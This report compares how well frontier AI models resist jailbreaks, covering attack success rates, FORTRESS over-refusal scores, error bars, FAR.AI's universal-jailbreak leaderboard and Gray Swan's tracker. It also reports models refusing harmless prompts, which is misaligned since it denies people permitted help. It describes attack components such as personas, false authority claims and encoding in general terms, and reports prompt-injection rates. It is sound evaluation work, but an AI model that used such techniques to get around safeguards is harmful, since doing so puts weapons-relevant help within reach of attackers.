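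Testers usually query a model through its API, the interface that other software uses, while most people use a chat product that may have extra filters. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that a consumer product resisted attacks that worked on its API model, for unknown reasons. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues held 56 long conversations with ChatGPT to see whether it would reinforce a user's delusions. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat product. ChatGPT-5, however, behaved slightly better through the API, so an API test exaggerated the difference between the two models. The conversations weren't jailbreaks, but the same problem could affect jailbreak comparisons.

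A model can also change while keeping its name. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Companies announce some changes, as when Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier. According to the security company F5, this classifier also flags some legitimate coding requests. Tests of Fable 5 from early June and mid-July would therefore cover different systems. Testers can best protect a comparison by alternating between the models over the same few days and repeating some of the first prompts at the end.

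Account bans are hard to include in a score. If a company exempts a tester's account from suspension, the score does not reflect the company's bans. This may matter little, since Adam Gleave of FAR.AI regards bans as weak for now, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. A report can still state how many blocked requests led to a suspension, so readers can judge whether an attack that needs hundreds of calls is practical.

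Finally, developers forbid different things. If A's developer bans a kind of security advice that B's developer allows, B will "fail" requests that it was never meant to refuse. Beyer and colleagues recommend using only requests that nearly every developer forbids, which suits a test of how hard it is to push a model away from its intended behaviour. But a government may reasonably want to know how much harmful help each product gives, including help that its developer permits. A test for that purpose should include requests that only some developers forbid.

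### Counting the harmless requests that a model refuses

A model can get an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so FORTRESS (Knight et al.) pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. One harmful prompt asks for a retelling of a famous 1950 robbery with modern technology, including how the robbers disable the security systems. The paired harmless prompt asks only for an account of the robbery.

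FORTRESS gives each model two scores. For the risk score, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about each harmful prompt, such as whether the response names specific ingredients for an explosive. Three AI judges vote on each question, and the score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. A response can therefore count as half harmful, so the score isn't an ASR. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The table shows the trade-off between the two scores, using some of the results on Scale AI's *Fortress* page from September 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones listed.

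| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with thinking | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| o3-mini | 30.05 | 5.65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.01 | 4.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 4 Opus did better than o3-mini on both scores, so on this test it is the better choice however much a buyer dislikes refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 are harder to rank because Sonnet's risk score was three points lower, but it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. A company serving chemistry teachers might well choose differently from one serving anonymous members of the public.

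From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the risk score nearly tripled while refusals of harmless prompts fell by almost four-fifths. The newer model may have been worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just as good at it but more willing to answer doubtful ones. These two scores aren't enough to tell which. A developer with an adjustable filter could find out by setting both versions to refuse the same share of harmless prompts, say 5%, and then comparing their risk scores, but outsiders usually can't adjust the filter.

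The harmless prompts need as much care as the harmful ones. Beyer and colleagues criticise a prompt from another benchmark that asks for an email resembling a phishing attempt, to learn the warning signs. Someone planning a real phishing attack might ask for the same thing, so refusing it isn't clearly a mistake. They prefer a question like how to stab a balloon to make it pop, which sounds violent but is plainly harmless.

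The harmless prompts in FORTRESS are deliberately close to dangerous topics, where models are more likely to refuse by mistake, so an over-refusal score of 5% doesn't mean that a model refuses 5% of ordinary questions. A larger successor, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), has 1,235 harmful tasks with harmless counterparts in English and Korean, so testers can check whether a difference between two models holds in both languages.

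### How much of the difference could be chance?

Suppose the comparison of models A and B was fair in every other way, and each tester used 200 randomly chosen requests. Attacks broke 20 of A's requests and 30 of B's, giving the ASRs of 10% and 15%. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out how to calculate the uncertainty in a difference like this. With ASRs p_A and p_B and n requests per model, the standard error is

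SE = √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n]

The standard error of the difference here is 3.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference of 5 points, so it runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points. B could be much easier to jailbreak than A, or slightly harder. Testing 200 requests per model is too few to tell, so this result isn't evidence that the two are equally safe. If the true rates are 10% and 15%, a tester would need nearly 700 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

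The formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it then gives a standard error of zero. The tester can instead find the highest true success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of no successes. For 200 requests, that means solving (1 − p)^200 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1.5%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as about 3/n after n requests without a success. The two-sided interval that Beyer and colleagues use gives a slightly more conservative limit of 1.8%. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3,000 requests without a success to lower the limit to 0.1%.

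The difference between zero successful attacks on one model and a few on another may be due to chance. If attacks on model A succeeded on none of 200 requests, attacks on model B would have to succeed on at least six before a standard test found a significant difference at the 5% level.

### Testing both models on the same requests

A tester can get a more precise answer from the same number of requests by using the same ones for both models. Some requests are hard for any attacker and others are easy, and using the same set removes much of that variation from the comparison. Let b be the number of requests that attacks broke only on A, and c the number they broke only on B. The standard error becomes

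SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The table shows two ways in which attacks could break 20 requests on A and 30 on B.

| Broken on both | Broken only on A | Broken only on B | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 27 | −1.5 to 11.5 points |
| 18 | 2 | 12 | 1.4 to 8.6 points |

In the first row, the overlap is what chance would produce, and pairing the results doesn't help. In the second, the models mostly fail on the same requests, and the evidence that B is easier to break is fairly strong. The ASRs are identical in both rows, so readers can't tell which case applies unless the tester publishes the result for each request. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly argues that one error bar per model on a leaderboard generally isn't enough to compare every pair.

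In Scale AI's results, the margins of error are 2.34 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk score and 2.68 for o3's. Treating the scores as separate samples gives an interval of about −0.5 to 6.6 points for the difference, so it is uncertain which model has the higher risk score. But both models received the same prompts, so a paired analysis might settle it. Pairing also works for equal-effort tests, because only the base requests have to match, not the attack prompts.

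Sending ten attack versions of each of 20 requests also produces 200 results, but it is less informative than testing 200 different requests, because a model that handles one version badly will probably handle others badly too. Miller recommends treating related items as a cluster, and found that doing so more than tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage. More generally, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small. A confidence interval based on a standard error that is 50% too small should be twice as wide.

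### Comparing many models at once

Seven models make 21 pairs to compare. If all seven were equally safe and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a tester would expect about one false difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each comparison has about a 0.24% chance of a false alarm.

Niloy and Rahaman compared seven models without correcting for multiple comparisons and found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs. Based on their published rates, about nine would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Six of those nine involve Mistral 7B, whose ASR of 62% was twice as high as any other model's. The evidence that Mistral did worst under that judge is therefore strong, but the order of the other six is much less certain. Since all seven models received the same prompts, a paired test might recover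 some of the differences lost to the correction.

Leaderboards have the same problem even when nobody runs a formal test, because a ranking implies a comparison between every pair. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After correction for the 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Jailbreak tests often have only a few hundred requests, far fewer than MMLU has questions, so their neighbouring ranks are likely to be less certain. A tester who cares about one pair can avoid most of the correction by naming that pair before the test begins.

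## What have head-to-head tests of leading models found?

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a test of four models against the same 1,500 attacks. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers usually compare a model's safeguards only with those of its predecessor. Buyers therefore rarely see rival products compared.

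### How FAR.AI made and screened its attacks

Timm and colleagues assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks.

| Building block | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example inside an unfinished document |
| Augmentation | 21 | Strengthens the attack, for example with a persona or a false claim of authority |
| Transformation | 17 | Disguises the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image |
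| Follow-up | 6 | Adds a fixed second message after the model's first reply |

Each attack has one core strategy, any mix of augmentations, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. The team allowed only one transformation because models often can't read a prompt disguised twice. The team took most of these components from papers, code repositories and online forums, but adapted them because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks.

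For the 1,000 random attacks, a program used the core strategies about equally often and chose everything else at random. For the other 500, an experienced red-teamer also used the core strategies about equally often, but chose augmentations, transformations and follow-ups that tend to work.

The 360 requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, half of them highly technical and half worded so that the harmful purpose is obvious. Sending every attack with every request to all four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the team screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

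| Stage | Requests in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

An attack that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response on compliance, relevance to the original request, and how many items it contained from a checklist of harmful content. A response had to pass on all three to count as a success.

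### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Random attacks that proved universal (of 1,000) | Expert-built attacks that proved universal (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Chance can't explain these differences. Even between Grok and Gemini, the 95% intervals for the random attacks don't overlap (about 50 to 80 per thousand for Grok and 11 to 28 for Gemini).

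On Grok, 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. But the two sets of attacks tended to succeed against the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains. The expert had mainly found better ways to exploit weaknesses that a random search also reveals.

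FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two columns together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. These are distinct combinations, but many share the same few effective components. If a developer blocked one of these components, many jailbreaks might stop working at once, so the totals are a poor measure of how many separate flaws need fixing.

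The previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. In biology, ten expert-built attacks were universal on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains the number was similar or higher on Grok 4.5.

Biology was the only domain where all four models resisted the attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is therefore wrong to say that a cheap attack on Grok 4.5 worked "across every domain we tested". Filtering is a likely reason for the biology result. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without any attack and recorded how many the service blocked before the model wrote anything. The table averages their results for the two kinds of request.

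| Plain requests blocked before the model answered | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Grok and Gemini blocked most biology requests before answering and had no universal jailbreaks in that domain. They blocked no cyber requests at that stage, and both had universal jailbreaks in cyber. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked hardly any chemistry requests before answering but also had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry, so its refusal training or other safeguards must have prevented them.

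Almost all the plain requests failed, whether or not they were blocked. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 180 technical requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each complied with one, and Claude with none.

### How the cost formula works

FAR.AI also estimates how much an attacker would pay to find one universal jailbreak. Its formula imagines someone with FAR.AI's toolkit who goes through the random attacks one by one and stops at the first that proves universal. With the symbols simplified, the expected cost for one model and one domain is:

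Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D

The first term, c, is the average price of a try, based on the length of the prompts and answers and on what the developer charges for them.

The term in brackets is the average number of tries the attacker spends on each attack. The attacker first tries the attack on eight requests and drops it unless it succeeds on at least four. The share of attacks that pass this screen is s. The attacker then tests each remaining attack on a total of 103 requests, including the first eight. With that sample size, the attacker has an 80% chance of accepting an attack that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time.

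V is the number of attacks tested, and W is the sum of each attack's chance of passing both the screen and the confirmation. V/W is therefore roughly how many attacks the attacker tries before finding a universal one. An attack that succeeded on exactly 75% of requests adds only a little over a third to W, because it would often fail a second, larger test.

D corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 when the successful attacks share no building blocks, apart from any common to every attack, and grows as they overlap more. This correction is debatable because someone picking at random from a thousand attacks, ten of which work, will reach the first working one equally soon whether or not the ten resemble each other. Overlap would matter more to an attacker who had to build a new list.

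Suppose a try costs 2 cents, 10% of attacks pass the screen, V is 1,000, W is 10 and D is 2. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 tries on each of 100 attacks, which costs $35. The near-duplicate correction doubles this to $70.

### Why the headline prices differ from the formula's

FAR.AI's headline prices are $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula's estimates are higher in every domain.

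| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The headline prices appear to be the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, a simpler calculation that Timm and colleagues also describe. Multiplying each price by the number of jailbreaks implies that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The calculation pools all five domains, so a jailbreak counts if it is universal in any one of them. It also leaves out the near-duplicate correction and the 103-request confirmation.

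*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an even lower price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, where the formula gives $206. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break at $24, but at $206 it is the most expensive of the four in which Grok broke. Timm and colleagues say the choice of method doesn't change the ranking of the models, and the published figures support that, but it can change the ranking of the domains.

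The screen has the largest effect on the cost estimates. If the attacker skips it and runs all 103 tries on every attack, the median cost across the domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was still the cheapest to break under every setting the team tried.

None of these prices includes the attacker's time, the work of building the toolkit, or the risk that a company suspends the account. Timm and colleagues say that, for someone without their tools, the figures are useful only for comparing models, so the $58 figure for Grok isn't an estimate of what an amateur would spend.

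### What does "over $14,200" mean?

When no attack is universal, W is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous cost. Timm and colleagues therefore use the rule of three to set W to about 3. With 1,000 random attacks, an attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average before finding a universal one.

That amount is a minimum for average spending, so a lucky attacker could spend far less. Even if only 3 attacks in 1,000 were universal, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. The technical report's claim that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this amount is therefore too strong.

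The minimum also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If the team had tried 2,000 random attacks at the same price per try and found nothing, the minimum would have doubled, although the models would be no safer.

The minimum is $14,200 for Claude and GPT in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. This match is strange because the formula starts with the price of an attempt, which differs between models. Companies charge different rates, and the answers vary in length.

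The $14,200 minimum also stays the same when the attacker skips the screen, though under the published formula it should change a lot. If almost no attack passes the screen, an attacker who uses it makes about 8 tries per attack instead of 103. So if $14,200 is right for an attacker who skips the screen, the minimum for one who uses it should be nearer $1,100. That is still well above the estimates for Grok and Gemini in the domains where they were jailbroken, but much less than the "hundredfold" gap FAR.AI advertises.

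FAR.AI seems to have used a single cap for the whole test. If so, "over $14,200" is best read as "none found", and the hundredfold gap is not a measured ratio. Readers can't tell from the figure whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

### What the judge could have missed

To check the judge, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand, then rechecked the 84 on which a person and the judge had disagreed. After the recheck, they found that the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The miss rate had been 28.5% before the recheck. Rechecking could only lower these rates, because it left out the responses on which the person and the judge had agreed.

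The judge misses some successful attacks, which makes the 75% threshold harder to reach. If it misses 23.6% of successes whatever the attack method, a method must actually succeed about 98% of the time to score 75%.

The real threshold is probably lower than that. For Grok and Gemini, the team deliberately chose a sample in which the judge had flagged about half the responses. People found that 28% of the unflagged responses were real jailbreaks. If the same share holds for an attack with 75% of its responses flagged, the attack's true success rate is about 80%. In either case, Grok and Gemini probably have more universal jailbreaks than FAR.AI counted.

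The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed 20 of 60 successes. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67% on average and usually fail. The judge may therefore have missed some biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini. Detecting biology jailbreaks was still possible, since the ten on Grok 4.3 passed.

The judge's miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown. The team checked 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are older than the models in the headline results. The labellers first thought five GPT-5.5 responses were jailbreaks the judge had missed, but they reversed all five labels on a second look. That left no successful attacks in either set, so the team could not calculate a miss rate.

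The absence of successes makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of attempts on either model worked. But if one of 1,500 attacks were a universal jailbreak, it would produce less than 0.1% of the responses, and a sample of 100 would almost certainly include none of them.

The judge could have missed a few universal jailbreaks on the two strongest models. But its errors are very unlikely to explain why Grok had 385 and Claude and GPT had none, because it would have had to miss successes far more often on some models than on others.

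The labellers were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and the test didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. A jailbreak counted if the answer was specific enough for an expert to assess. Timm and colleagues plan to measure answer quality in later versions.

### A minimum standard, without adaptive attacks

FAR.AI built the test around its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discoverable attack using the techniques it lists can reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. It requires only defences that developers have described publicly and that several already use.

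It is easier to prove that a model fails the standard than that it meets it. A single universal jailbreak is enough to show that a model fails, as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,500 attacks, but the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also stress that even a model that meets the standard may not be secure.

The test's largest gap is its lack of adaptive attacks. The team left them out because each needs its own search against a live model, which would be too expensive to repeat for so many attacks and requests. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, told The Cognitive Revolution that the test is deliberately not as hard as it could be.

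Harder tests have found universal jailbreaks in at least one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI's own report on GPT-5.6 describes others that the UK AI Security Institute found. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's, but they show that a score of zero on its test can't support a claim that a model has no universal jailbreaks.

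FAR.AI didn't measure over-refusal either, so its results don't show whether the filters that blocked all 360 plain requests to Claude Fable 5 also block harmless questions.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, which range from topics that SecureBio thinks should be restricted to ones it thinks should be open to everyone. Most models' scores barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%.

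So the model was refusing most of the harmless prompts at the start of that period. Some of those prompts border on dangerous, so it probably refused ordinary biology questions less often. SecureBio doesn't attack the models, so its results can't show whether the change also made this model easier to jailbreak.

### Gray Swan's tracker

FAR.AI promised to add new models to its leaderboard as they came out, but its published results are from tests in June and July 2026. For newer models, the best source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December. Gray Swan keeps the contents of the tracker's 17 benchmarks private so that developers can't train on them.

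Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, in single messages and in longer conversations. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on each. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
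| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In Gray Swan's tests, an attempt on Gemini 4 Neon was about four times as likely to succeed as one on GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry, and about twice as likely in biology. These gaps are much smaller than the one FAR.AI found between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. But FAR.AI counted reusable attacks while Gray Swan measures single attempts, so the smaller gaps don't show that Google has caught up.

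Low success rates per attempt can still add up. If every request were equally easy to break and the tries were independent, at least one of 15 tries would succeed 36% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in biology and 62% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Uneven difficulty would lower those figures, and an attacker who learned from refusals could raise them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

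Gray Swan reports prompt injection separately and scores it differently, as the chance that at least one of up to 15 attacks succeeds. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

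The 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and the 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra in biology come from different attacks, on different tasks, with different numbers of tries, so they don't show that the two models are about equally safe.

Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes models that the tracker ranks. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's own model ranked last on prompt injection, which is some evidence that the partnership didn't tilt that ranking in Nvidia's favour.

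Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that the relaunched contest offered $300,000 in prizes. In a contest from 16 to 27 November, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

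Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing which models people attack. But people can still notice which model is easy to break and concentrate on it, so the rates partly reflect where they chose to spend their time. Skill also varied a great deal. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 red-teamers that Gray Swan lists beside the contest results broke any model.

### Government comparisons

Governments have published less information to help buyers choose between products. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, one system took ten minutes to break and another took more than seven hours. This shows how widely safeguards differ, but the comparison doesn't rank products. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Gray Swan's results for Nemotron and Kimi are consistent with this, although they concern prompt injection.

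The US government's AI centre at NIST has worked with Scale AI on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on 600 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses.

DualChem measures how accurately models answer questions and whether they weigh the risks. It isn't a jailbreak test, because nobody disguises the questions or tries to get around a refusal. The models were right about 50% of the time, and the best about 67%. Even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they answered in most cases, a risk that attack success rates don't measure.

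### Where the rankings agree

The tests from mid-2026 agree most closely on which models are strongest and weakest. FAR.AI found Claude Fable 5 among the strongest and Grok 4.5 the weakest. In August, F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. Cisco's earlier multi-turn test, by Conley and Chang, also found that Claude and GPT models did much better than Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast.

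This agreement is fairly strong evidence because the three organisations ran separate tests, and Cisco used adaptive conversations while FAR.AI used fixed attacks. If one team's ranking had resulted from its choice of requests or judge, the others would probably have got a different ranking. The evidence for the order at the top is weaker. FAR.AI's test couldn't distinguish Claude from GPT. Claude did better than GPT in Cisco's test, but that test covered older models.

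The agreement also applies only to those versions. F5 Labs had ranked Grok 4.5 last, but its later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. F5's test differs from FAR.AI's, so Grok 4.7 could still have universal jailbreaks. But a buyer who rejected Grok 4.7 because of Grok 4.5's results would be relying on a score for a different system.

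## How do developers report jailbreak results, and what are the results used for?

Developers publish most of their jailbreak results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. The company chooses the tests and usually runs them itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reports that the company ran most of its evaluations in-house. Regulators and customers still rely on these documents, because few outsiders can test a model before its release.

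### Figures from late 2026 that don't compare

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. This is good evidence that Astra resists these attacks better than Sol, but it doesn't help much in comparing Astra with Claude. The table lists these results with three that Anthropic has published since July.

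| System | Published result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% refused | Refusals on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over 99% blocked | How well a new classifier stops one known technique |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | The worst flaw that testers found |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 | How often the classifiers fired in early product testing |

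OpenAI's 91.5% and Anthropic's 99% are not directly comparable, because Anthropic built its classifier to stop the technique used in the test, while OpenAI's set covers cyber jailbreaks more broadly. The two figures also seem to describe different safeguards. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to new training of the model itself, and a filter may still block a request that Astra doesn't refuse. Anthropic's figure is for the classifier, and the model may refuse a request that gets past it. The remaining 8.5% in OpenAI's result is not Astra's attack success rate (ASR), because a model can answer without giving harmful help.

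Help Net Security reports a drop in blocks for Fable 5.2. This is welcome for users but ambiguous as a safety result, because a classifier would block less if it had become either more accurate or weaker. Readers need the robustness results to interpret the drop, and Anthropic says that robustness hasn't changed.

The precision of the result also depends on sample size. If the 91.5% came from 200 attacks, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 95%. With 2,000 attacks, it would run from about 90% to 93%.

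The cards do disclose some of the conditions needed for a comparison. Anthropic's launch results for Fable 5 included both static and adaptive attacks, and OpenAI's card for Astra plots robustness against the number of attempts. In each section of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic states whether it tested Fable or Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI applies more conservative safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk, so a red-teamer with a flagged account may be attacking a stricter system than a new user would. A card that reports a single rate for Astra should state which kind of account the testers used.

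Both companies also use outside testers. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluation nonprofit METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. OpenAI bases its claim that Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. It then fixes the problems the testers find.

Once a model is public, researchers can attack it without the developer's help. In June, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Testing both makes sense because at launch Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked.

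Google and xAI appear to share less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which uses US letter grades, gave Anthropic an A− for information sharing, OpenAI a B, and Google DeepMind and xAI a C each. For risk assessment, Google DeepMind got a C+ and xAI a D. These grades cover each company's safety work broadly, so they don't show what a particular card leaves out about jailbreaks. In July, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the top three places.

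### Why report results before and after safeguards?

An ASR doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak, which depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report both a model's dangerous capabilities before they add safeguards and its resistance to misuse afterwards.

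They illustrated this with four models that are now old. They estimated capability with multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, which were mild enough not to trigger the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
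|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only capability is measured, but GPT-4o complied far more often. Measuring only compliance would also miss a difference between o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They complied at similar rates, but o1 scored much higher on chemistry knowledge and would be more useful to anyone who got past its safeguards.

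A difference in accuracy between two models matters more as attacks improve. Suppose both models comply with 10% of dangerous requests and, when they comply, one answers correctly 75% of the time and the other 45%. An attacker gets correct answers to 7.5% of requests from the first and 4.5% from the second, a gap of three percentage points. If a new jailbreak makes both models comply every time, the gap grows to 30 points. A developer who had published only the compliance rates would not have warned readers of this.

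The case study is only a demonstration. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so their capability scores are substitutes for scores measured on those models. They chose their cut-offs for concern, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, only as illustrations. Their argument doesn't depend on these numbers, because any single figure would hide one of the two differences.

At the time, most companies reported either a model's capabilities before safeguards or its results with safeguards, but not both. OpenAI had published both for o1, while Anthropic had published only capabilities for Claude 3.5, and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic's 2026 system cards are more complete, and they show that "before safeguards" can mean several things. Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has looser limits on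 cyber and biology than Fable 5.1, but its training still leads it to refuse some harmful requests.

A model's safety results can differ between the developer's website and the API. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on the Claude website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. A company that uses Mythos through the API and writes its own system prompt might not get that improvement.

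Publishing exact capability scores could help attackers decide which model is most worth jailbreaking or stealing. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers at least disclose whether a model crosses a danger threshold set in advance, which would reveal less than exact scores. They also want government institutes to test versions of the models without safeguards, under strict security, so that outsiders can check developers' claims.

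### What bug bounties have found

A bug bounty pays outsiders to look for flaws. Anthropic has run several for its Constitutional Classifiers. In the original programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours in total attacking a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an updated version to the public for a week. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Four succeeded on all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

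In automated tests of the updated version, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. About 440 prompts still worked, so a system can let through hundreds of individual attacks even when universal jailbreaks are very hard to find. A report that includes only the bounty result or only the success rate omits one of these findings.

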